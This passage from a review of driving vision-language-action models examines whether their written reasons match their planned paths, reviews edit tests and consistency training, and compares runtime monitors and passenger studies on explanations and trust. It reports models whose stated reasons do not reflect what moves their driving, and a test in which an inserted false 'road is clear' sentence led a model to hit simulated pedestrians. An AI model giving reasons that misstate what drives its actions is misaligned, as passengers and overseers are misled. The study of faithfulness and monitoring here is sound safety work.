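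| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text, but its content mattered less. On DriveLM, deleting AutoVLA's reasons moved its path by 45 centimetres, while inserting a decision from an unrelated scene moved it by about one centimetre. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

Alpamayo-1.5 did nearly the opposite. All three changes to the content of its text changed its path, but deleting the text had almost no effect. Both results are possible because, if the camera images and the text both indicate slowing, the images are enough when the text is missing, just as the red light was enough in the earlier braking rule when the stopped car was gone. A false sentence can still change the path because it conflicts with the images. The released Alpamayo-R1 learned only from examples, whereas Alpamayo-1.5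 was also trained with reinforcement learning meant to make its text and path agree, which may explain why it responds more consistently to content.

The largest content effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is only weakly coupled to its driving, but this comparison is harsh because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the lane markings. Even a model that followed its text perfectly would move its path only a metre or two if the text changed from nudging left to nudging right. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. It would be fairer to compare this movement with how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new text.

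Displacement also doesn't measure direction. If the text changes to "nudge right", a path that moves a metre to the left counts as much as one that moves a metre to the right.

### False pedestrians and a repeated word

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did measure whether a car's plan changed in the direction its reasoning called for. The team, from Uber's self-driving lab, tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text about a pedestrian who was not there, and the distance it planned to travel over the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres. Text about a stopped car cut the distance by 0.39 metres, and text calling for acceleration increased it by 0.08 metres. All three changes were in the direction the text called for.

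These small effects can add up because a car replans many times a second. When the researchers kept the false text about a stopped car in place while the model drove, the car was 20.1 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. Manalu and colleagues measured the displacement of a single plan, which can greatly understate how much the text affects driving.

The text can influence the car's driving too much. The researchers placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a stopped car filling the lane, apparently because the car was too conspicuous for the text to override. With its own text, the model stopped every time in all three situations.

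Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit, because Alpamayo was trained on real camera images and may process simulated ones less accurately. Even so, they point out that text is a better explanation if it influences the path, but a mistake in that text can then cause a crash.

ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so its results do not have this weakness. The researchers took a passage that ORION had once written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. Then they tried two meaningless versions:

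| Inserted text | Steps at which the planned distance fell | Average change over 3 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original braking passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text clearly influenced ORION's path, but its meaning did not. A single repeated word slowed the car nearly twice as much as the original passage did.

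Yet ORION's text agreed with its driving between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13%, partly because it braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking. An auditor who checked only whether the words matched the driving would have trusted the wrong model. ORION's text and path matched because both responded to the same images.

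### Left of the car or left of the lane

Manalu and colleagues also made a comparison of this kind. They took scenes in which a model's unedited reasoning committed it to going left or right, and checked on which side of the car's starting direction the planned path ended:

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
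| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance. But "nudge left" usually means left within the lane, and the lane may bend. On a bend with a 300-metre radius, a car following its lane at 10 metres per second ends up about 7 metres to one side after 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo's plan. A nudge of 1.5 metres the other way would not change which side it ends on.

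*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a trash bin, but its planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its starting direction because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the path did move left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The endpoint test would still have counted the plan as a contradiction.

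A second problem is that the test can miss a car swinging out around a truck and returning to the centre of its lane before the plan ends. AutoVLA's endpoints lie so far apart that many of its statements were probably about turning at junctions, where neither problem matters much. The 93% and the 46% may therefore come from different tasks.

This does not fully explain Alpamayo-1.5's result, because on straight roads lasting nudges should still have separated the "left" and "right" endpoints by more than a centimetre. Yu and colleagues offer a better estimate because people judged each path using the map, the video and the stated manoeuvre. Among 100 plans whose reasons were sound, 26 paths did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. That failure rate is high for an explanation, but about half what the endpoint test suggests.

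### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what matters in a road scene. Its 7,285 questions distinguish three kinds of object. At a junction, a green light is "active" because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian beside the crossing is "dormant" because she would affect the car only if she stepped out. A parked van off to the side is a "distractor". A typical question asks whether the car would behave differently without one of these objects.

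Guessing would get 45.8% of the answers right, since most questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options. The best of the 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6%. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, got 69.3%. Four driving VLAs did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%.

A model that understands the road may still score below chance, because the researchers counted answers in an unexpected format as wrong, and NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to write one-sentence reasons rather than answer test questions. Even so, the score means developers cannot assume that a model that writes fluent reasons can also identify causes. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the error of the planned paths (a correlation of −0.1, where 0 means no relation).

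Chembu and colleagues then took a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light and replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with each of five substitutes, including an emergency stop for a red light, a left turn and a right turn. The planned path did not visibly change. They conclude that the planner never reads the reasoning, which contradicts the measurements by Manalu and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues on the same model.

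Some of the disagreement is easy to explain. The result comes from one scene, which the researchers judged by looking at plots. The false pedestrian in CARLA shortened Alpamayo-1.5's plan by 0.35 metres over two seconds, about 2% of the distance a car covers in that time at 30 km/h. A change that small is hard to see on a plot but can still add up over many plans. Manalu and colleagues also edited sentences in the model's own style and used NVIDIA's dataset, which has the camera format Alpamayo expects, while Chembu and colleagues used scenes from nuScenes, which lacks that format.

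One of their results is harder to reconcile. The five substitutes made no difference even when the team hid both the images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the only useful information. Perhaps the planner fails in an unfamiliar way when it has so little input. Or the new text may never have reached the planner, which would give the same result as a planner that ignores text. The other two teams guarded against this by reinserting the model's own reasoning through the same route. Nguyen and colleagues found that doing so changed nothing, as it should. The evidence from hundreds of scenes deserves more weight than evidence from one, and it suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's text does influence its path, though usually less than its cameras do.

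### Reasons that do not fit the scene

A stated reason can also influence the car's path and still be false. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on a set of driving questions called DriveBench, and found that they often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing. The models had evidently learned what usually happens on roads and could answer from that.

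Driving VLAs do better in some tests. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object given as a model's reason, the new reasoning consistently left it out, but the path did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the edited images, its stated plan changed to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

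In Nguyen and colleagues' scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's texts mentioned things that were not there, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 19% of Alpamayo-1.5's. Yu and colleagues read 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons from realistic simulated drives and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because the scene did not support them. The reasons were sound in 40 of 52 cases of following another car, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, where an explanation is needed more.

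Changes in the stated reasons may still be a useful warning sign. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 in 1,996 scenarios, adding noise, fog and other faults to the camera images. According to Yu and colleagues, the path moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. This does not show that the reasons moved the path, because thick fog could have disrupted both.

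### Whether reasoning improves the driving

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing reasons first improves a model's driving. Song and colleagues trained their own driving models with and without various kinds of information. Manalu and colleagues report that planning stayed strong without the written reasoning, and even without images, but got worse when the models lost text inputs such as the car's own motion and its route. Song and colleagues proposed the "reasoning–planning decoupling hypothesis", that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

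Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A model that never learned to write reasons may find another way to drive just as well, so its equal performance does not show that a model with reasons ignores them. The strong results without images may also reflect an easy driving test, as on nuScenes, where the car's own motion predicts much of its path.

Developers report gains from reasoning, but it is hard to tell how much the words contribute. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA staff, lists results for many reasoning models. AutoDrive-R², which criticises and revises its own reasoning, had an average path error of 0.19 metres, compared with 1.45 for its base model. That gain reflects its whole training, so the written reasons may account for only part of it. Another model, OneVL, reasons mostly in lists of numbers that people cannot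 read. It scored 88.8 on a standard driving test and took 4.5 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.3 and took 6.6 seconds.

Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a "training-time scaffold", which developers remove once the model has learned from it. That may well be good engineering, but it would leave the finished car with no stated reasons to check.

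Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined more closely how reinforcement learning had changed Alpamayo. One of them, Marco Pavone, also works at NVIDIA, so the team had little reason to be biased against the model. An annotator compared the model's text before and after this training in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the text had stayed the same or got worse, so the stated reasons often didn't show what had improved the driving.

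Written reasoning can also make a car drive worse. On one empty road in the CARLA simulator, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car did not finish any of its four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

### Training the text and the path to agree

Foutter and colleagues then tried to train a model to give more faithful reasons. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it plans a path. A second network, which they call Pinocchio, estimates whether five links hold:

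1. The description fits the images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

The driving model earns a reward for an accurate path and for each link that Pinocchio finds consistent. In simplified form,

reward = −path error + Σ log(probability that the link is consistent).

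The logarithm heavily penalizes even a single badly broken link. The penalty is about 0.1 if Pinocchio gives a link a 90% chance of being consistent, and about 4.6 if it gives a 1% chance.

The training data came from the United States, and the researchers tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
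| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for path accuracy and Pinocchio's links | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but also increased the path error by about 4%, which seems a reasonable trade-off. The improvement over the third method is much smaller, and the comparison may favour Pinocchio because it learned from labels by Google's Gemini model, which also graded the final test. The majority human judgment agreed with Gemini's on 87% to 95% of links, so the labels are decent, but a model could still learn to match Gemini's particular habits.

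Foutter and colleagues also edited dangers such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both words and path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference, five scenes against three, is too small to show that faithful training makes a car safer. Every model failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

Pinocchio notes that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A model could satisfy all five links by describing the pedestrian, justifying slowing for her, choosing to slow and then slowing down, even if its planner responded only to the van. Pinocchio never changes the text to see whether the path changes with it. One of the rival training methods did base the model's reward on such changes, but it produced a consistent chain in only 43.9% of cases, hardly more than training for accuracy alone.

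### Checking each plan as the car drives

Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, propose leaving the model unchanged and raising an alarm when its path does not match its stated manoeuvre. They compared three kinds of monitor on the 100 plans with sound reasons, 26 of which were inconsistent plans. The simplest turned the text and the path into fixed labels and compared them. The second gave a language model the text and the raw points of the path. The third added each point's position relative to the lane, which corrects errors like the one with the trash bin.

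| Monitor | Inconsistent plans caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 |
| Raw path, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Path relative to lane, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Path relative to lane, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 |

Providing lane positions helped more than using a stronger language model. A small model given lane positions did better overall than Claude Opus 5.5 given raw points.

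The alarms have some value for safety. People judged 27% of the inconsistent plans unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans, although it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. Two simple safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most four of the nine. (Yu and colleagues chose these as basic points of comparison, and better monitors of that kind exist.)

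Speed is a serious obstacle to checking plans. Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and one of the better language models took 3.75 seconds to check one. Jev, which returns only a probability, took about a tenth of a second, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the consistent plans. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. With one small model, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but the share of inconsistencies caught fell from 88% to 60%.

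Before testing the monitor, Yu and colleagues manually removed the 50 plans with unreliable reasons, and a car on the road would have nobody to do that. If Alpamayo-1.5 invented a stopped car and braked for it, the text and the path would agree, so the monitor would not flag the plan. The monitor would also pass most of ORION's plans, because they usually match ORION's text, even though repeating the word "depicts" slowed ORION more than its own reasons did.

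## Do explanations help people predict the car, or only trust it?

A program can compare a car's stated reason with its planned path, but the people inside usually have only that reason and the view through the windscreen. Most studies of how explanations affect these people have measured their trust in the car.

In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues define trust in automation in the usual way, as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is warranted, or calibrated, when it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people either leave a good system unused because they trust it too little or use it where it fails because they trust it too much (overtrust).

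Suppose a driver would leave the car in control in 90% of the situations it handles well and 90% of those it handles badly. Her trust is high but not warranted, because it doesn't depend on whether the car can handle the situation. A good explanation might cut the second figure to 20% without changing the first. Her overall trust would then fall slightly, so the explanation would look like a failure on a questionnaire about trust.

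Being able to predict the car is different from trusting it. A passenger who knows that the car slows for vans but not for pedestrians can predict it well, and should trust it less because of that knowledge.

### Predicting what the model will do

In a simulatability test, an observer predicts a model's output with and without an explanation, and the score is the difference in accuracy. The user study of OCTET's counterfactuals was this kind of test.

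The test is less informative if the observer predicts the very decision that the explanation describes. Anyone who hears "slowing for the pedestrian" can predict that the car will slow, even if the pedestrian had nothing to do with it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this. They check whether the observer can guess the output from the explanation alone, sort the explanations into those that give the answer away ("leaking") and those that don't, and count both groups equally:

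score = ½ × (average gain in accuracy, leaking + average gain in accuracy, not leaking)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and that without explanations the observer is right 70% of the time in both groups. With explanations, the observer is right every time in the leaking group but only half the time in the other. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, but the adjusted score is only ½ × (30 − 20) = 5 points, because the explanations that didn't give the answer away misled the observer.

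Hase and colleagues tested language models, not cars. Their score measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers, adjusted for explanations that give the answer away. On common-sense questions, explanations written by people scored 14.7 points. One model's explanations scored −7.1, although an observer who read them predicted 81% of that model's answers. The adjusted score was unrelated to BLEU, a word-matching score.

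They also asked online workers to rate the explanations. The ratings did not follow the adjusted score either, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. If passengers judge in the same way, they will prefer sentences that make the car's action obvious, whether or not the reason is informative. (The observer in the main test was itself a language model, and its scores for single examples agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, with a correlation of 0.29.)

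For cars, it is simpler to test people on new scenes, as the OCTET study did, because a sentence about one junction can't give away what the car does at the next. But the new scenes have to separate the possible causes of the car's behavior. Suppose the car slows for pedestrians, but a passenger believes it slows for vans. If every test scene with a pedestrian also contains a van, the passenger will still predict every slowdown correctly.

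### Before the car acts or after

*Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) tested the common advice that a car should explain an action before taking it, using eight people in a driving simulator. Trust averaged 5.9 when the explanation came first and 5.6 in each of the other three conditions. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the team declined to draw conclusions. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) nevertheless cites the study as concluding that drivers prefer to hear the explanation first.

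*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports the full experiment, with 32 people. Each took four simulated drives in a car that needed no supervision. On every drive, the car made three unexpected but reasonable manoeuvres. It explained its manoeuvres seven seconds beforehand on one drive, within one second afterwards on another, and not at all on a third. On the remaining drive, it explained them seven seconds beforehand and then asked for permission.

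People trusted the car most when it explained its action beforehand, significantly more than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013). But the drives with an explanation before or after the action, taken together, did not produce significantly more trust than the drive with none (p = 0.48), and anxiety hardly differed between the four drives (p = 0.67). People thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent than the one that just announced its action.

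Each condition also had its own set of events, which may account for some of the difference in trust. For example, an oversized vehicle blocked the road on the "before" drive, while a truck stopped abruptly on the "after" drive.

A seven-second warning is also easier to give in a simulator, where the researchers know what is coming. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time. Alpamayo doesn't plan quite that far ahead, so a car using it could not base such an early warning on its planned path. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres in front, the car has less than a second. Early explanations are therefore more practical for lane changes and detours than for emergencies.

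### How much to say

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) measured how people drove as well as how they felt. Their 64 participants, all students, steered a simulated car that braked by itself for sudden obstacles. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both messages in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard "Obstacle ahead." This is a large gap, about 1.3 standard deviations. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference to driving compared with silence. The drivers who heard both parts drove most safely but had the least positive feelings.

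Drivers who hear "Car is braking" learn almost nothing they cannot already feel. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message made drivers passive by implying that the car was in charge, even though they still had to steer. This is a reason to be wary of messages that sound helpful but don't explain the car's action, though the evidence is thin. Of six safety measures, only road-edge excursions showed a significant effect (p < 0.01). If the six were independent, at least one would reach that level by chance about 6% of the time.

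In Wang's simulator study, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, the 39 drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. The two studies differ on whether drivers like detail, but in both, the version people liked best was not clearly the safest.

### Vague explanations and wrong ones

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides as passengers. On one ride the explanations were vague, with "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two they were specific, and some contained mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The car drove properly every time. Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

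| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The paper's abstract links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, but the difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is negligible. The mistakes had a much bigger effect, raising anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations between the two rides with specific explanations.

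A company may be tempted to use the vague explanations in the first row, because passengers felt as safe with them as with specific explanations that were nearly always right. Vague wording can also hide poor perception, since "vehicle" is correct whether the car recognises a van or mistakes it for a bus. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier research in which placebo explanations, which contain no real information, had similar positive effects to real ones. Few driving studies include a placebo, but in the online study of CW-Net, Kenny and colleagues told the control group only that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations".

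Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, isolated the effect of wrong explanations. In an online experiment, 232 people watched short videos of simulated drives. Each person saw the same drive with three different explanations. For instance, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the explanation was that it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist.

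| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the car's driving fell by nearly half, although the driving was identical. People evidently treat an explanation as evidence of how well the car drives. That can be sensible, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make worse mistakes later. The drop in confidence also suggests that a fluent, accurate-sounding explanation could make bad driving look better, though Kaufman and colleagues did not test this. They also did not include a drive without explanations, so the results can't show whether people trust the car more with accurate explanations than with none.

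The mistakes in both studies were also easy to see. Passengers can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but if the car's explanation is that it slowed for a pedestrian, they can't see that it really slowed for the van beside her. People can miss even the errors they are able to check. Kaufman and colleagues cite work outside driving in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway.

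A more basic limitation is that the cars in these experiments drove well. Du and colleagues scripted reasonable manoeuvres, Omeiza and colleagues kept the perception errors from affecting the driving, and Kaufman and colleagues discarded three scenarios because the car had driven imperfectly. That makes the effect of the explanation easier to isolate, but such studies can't show whether people would stop trusting a car that drives badly. Anyone who shows explanations in a cabin and sees trust rise has learned that passengers like the display. To learn about safety, they would have to include drives on which the car makes mistakes and check whether people rely on it less.

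### On real roads

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on passengers in real vehicles rather than a simulator, using a mixed-reality display. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no causes.

The display is an auxiliary output, so the study suggests that a picture of the surroundings is enough to raise trust, whether or not the car uses it to decide how to drive. Passengers may well still benefit from knowing that the car has detected a cyclist. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, the study also relied on a "wizard" experimenter, a person who stands in for part of the automation.

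Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, criticise the field for relying on surveys, simulators and staged automation of this kind, often with participants who already like technology. They ran field studies with 144 people and self-driving vehicles in real traffic, recording brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and voice to infer how people felt. They were studying user experience rather than whether explanations help passengers predict the vehicle, but the same set-up could be used to test that.

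A car may not need to announce every event to keep its passengers' trust. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. On some rides, the car announced every event immediately. On others, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. The selective version interrupted passengers much less and seemed more appropriate to them, and their trust did not differ between the two versions. The researchers had decided in advance when the car would speak, so a real car would still have to detect what its passenger was doing.

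### Where explanations have helped

Reducing a passenger's anxiety is worthwhile even if it makes nobody safer. Du and colleagues found no reduction in anxiety, but they describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and others in which advance warnings with a reason made drivers less anxious and more alert. Du and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Koo's drivers were still partly in control, so unexplained braking would have startled them more.

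Explanations can also correct mistaken beliefs. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) concludes that well-designed explanations helped drivers orient themselves in an unexpected situation and judge the car's behaviour accurately. Accurate judgement is closer to warranted trust than a higher trust rating would be. An explanation can also lower trust when less trust is warranted, as CW-Net's display did in the cyclist test.

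In two simulator experiments in *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), drivers' trust fell temporarily after a malfunction, but not among those who had a more transparent system. This result is harder to interpret. If these drivers already knew about the limitation, a single failure gave them no reason to change their minds and their steady trust was warranted, but if the information only reassured them, they missed a warning. Their trust ratings would be the same in both cases, so telling the two apart would require measuring how ready they were to take over in the next difficult situation.

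### Passengers, supervising drivers and remote operators

Suppose a car gives the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian" when it was responding to a van. Everyone who believes the explanation will wrongly conclude that the car slows for pedestrians, but they can act on that conclusion in different ways.

A passenger in a robotaxi can't steer or brake, so an explanation won't change what happens on that ride. It may influence her later choices, such as whether to report the odd braking or let her teenage son ride alone. An explanation that comes 20 seconds late can therefore often be good enough for her.

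A driver who must supervise the car is in more danger. After hearing the explanation a few times, she may look away as the car approaches a pedestrian with no van nearby, and the car will continue at 50 km/h. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) note in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a takeover usually lasts a few seconds in total. Saying "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes more than two of those seconds, during which the car travels about 30 metres. In an emergency she needs a short signal to take over. A full explanation is more useful before or after the trip, when it can teach her what the car cannot do.

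Some displays show a supervising driver how uncertain the car is instead of giving a reason. Omeiza and colleagues describe work by Kunze and others in which an animated heartbeat conveyed uncertainty and helped people adjust their trust, while a display at the edge of their vision reduced workload and helped them take over control more effectively. These displays depend on the car's estimate of its uncertainty, so they will still reassure the driver when the car is wrong but that estimate is low.

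Remote operators, who help a car from a control room, need to know about the mistakes that vague wording hides. Omeiza and colleagues argue that telling operators about perception errors could help them recognise when to take control. An operator depends on the video and data that the car sends, and may find it harder than a passenger to notice that the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. Participants in all of these experiments sat in the car or watched as if they were in it, so the results give a company no evidence of how remote operators would respond to its passenger messages.

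## How should engineers test an explanation before relying on it?

Unlike a passenger, an engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful before using it, by rerunning the model, editing its camera images or scrambling its weights. In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze list several tests, such as changing the input or using a model whose true reasons the tester already knows. They also observe that researchers on self-driving have mostly run user studies, which measure qualities such as trust and plausibility rather than faithfulness.

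### Five tests, in order

Suppose that a heat map, a concept score or a sentence gives the pedestrian at the kerb as the reason why the car slowed at the junction. A team can run five tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | What a pass allows the team to do |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the model's weights with random numbers. Does the explanation change? | Go on testing the method on this model |
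| Remove the pedestrian. Does the car still slow? | State that she affected the speed in this scene |
| Show people the explanations. Do they predict the model better in new scenes? | Use the explanations to teach people about scenes of that kind |
| Apply a method that works differently. Do the two agree? | Spend less time on rival explanations |
| Repeat all of this after a software update. Are the results the same? | Apply the earlier findings to the new version |

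Engineers should first randomize the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes, because this test needs no new scenes and a method that fails it is not worth testing further. They should randomize one stage at a time, including the last stages before the steering. Some driving VLAs, such as Alpamayo, write their explanation before a separate network plans the path. Randomizing that network would ruin the driving but leave the explanation unchanged, so the explanation can't help anyone find a fault there, however well it fits the scene.

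Removing the pedestrian takes more work, and one removal is not enough. Four different rules could all make the car slow from 50 to 30 km/h when a pedestrian and a van are both present:

| Objects in the scene | Slows for pedestrians | Slows for vans | Slows for either | Slows only for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian and van | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pedestrian | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
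| Van | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Removing only the pedestrian leaves two rules possible whatever the car does, but running all four scenes identifies the rule. The team should decide beforehand how large a change in speed counts. It should also remove something the explanation did not mention, such as a litter bin, to measure how much the editing itself disturbs the planner. (If the explanation is a sentence, editing the words tests whether they moved the car. Removing the pedestrian tests whether they were true.)

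An explanation can pass the removal test and still lead people to mispredict what the car will do in other scenes. For example, a car might slow for a pedestrian only because she is wearing a bright yellow coat. "It slowed for the pedestrian" would be true, but a reader would expect the car to slow for a man in a dark coat too. The team can check for this by testing people's predictions in new scenes, as the OCTET study did. Some of those scenes need to include people in dark coats, and accurate predictions in daylight are little evidence that predictions will be accurate at night.

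Agreement between two explanation methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have the same flaw. Gradients and masking one region at a time agree perfectly about the earlier braking rule, yet both assign zero importance to the two things that made the car brake. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the team a reason to run more removal tests.

An even better test is whether the method can identify a cause that the team planted itself. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Output Type Before Quality*, using 1,996 recorded clips. Each disturbed version of a clip contained one of seven disturbances, such as fog, motion blur or extra brightness. They were particularly interested in "silent failures", where the endpoint of the driving model's path moved by more than a metre but its stated reasons stayed the same. SHAP put the right disturbance among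 its top five factors in only 52.9% of the silent failures they matched. In one of them, the path deviated by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, and SHAP ranked the planted disturbance, extra brightness, eighth.

SHAP may not be the only cause of this poor result. It was explaining a simpler stand-in model that predicted how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

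A busy team is most likely to skip the update test. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite work by Salay and others which found that different training runs can give different results on the same data. A retrained network may therefore start to rely on the van even if the old one did not. The team can test every new version on the same fixed set of scenes, including the four above. Explanations will vary a little between versions anyway, so the team can measure how much variation is normal by training the same version several times from different random starting weights and comparing the explanations.

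### How much a sensible heat map should reassure anyone

A heat map that highlights the pedestrian should give engineers little reassurance, though many will find it reassuring. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her network uses a shortcut, such as slowing for vans. Suppose also that heat maps look sensible in 95% of cases when a network uses the right cue, and in 80% of cases when it uses a shortcut. Seeing a sensible heat map should then lower her estimate of the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to about 17%.

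Out of 1,000 such networks, 200 use a shortcut, and 160 of those produce a sensible map. The other 800 use the right cue, and 760 of those produce a sensible map. The chance of a shortcut after seeing a sensible map is therefore

160 / (160 + 760) ≈ 17%.

The map has lowered her suspicion from 20% to about 17%. A map that looked wrong would have raised it to 50%, because 40 of the networks with a shortcut and 40 of the others produce such maps. In this example, a heat map is a reasonable way to find a problem, but a map that looks fine is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

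Ten sensible maps in a row would lower her suspicion to about 4% if each were independent evidence, but maps of the same network are unlikely to be independent. If the van usually stands next to a pedestrian, and the method produces large, blurry patches, the map will cover the pedestrian every time.

Removing the van is a better test because networks with the right cue respond very differently from networks with a shortcut. If 95% of networks with the right cue still slow for the pedestrian when the van is gone, but only 10% of networks with a shortcut do (these numbers are also invented), then seeing the car slow lowers the chance of a shortcut from 20% to under 3%.

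Nobody knows these percentages at the start, but a team can estimate them by training some networks with a planted shortcut and some without, then counting how often each kind passes. Omeiza and Kunze list a version of this method, called data staining. The estimates apply only to shortcuts similar to the planted ones, but even a rough estimate is better than an engineer's impression that a map looks right.

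### What an explanation adds to a safety case

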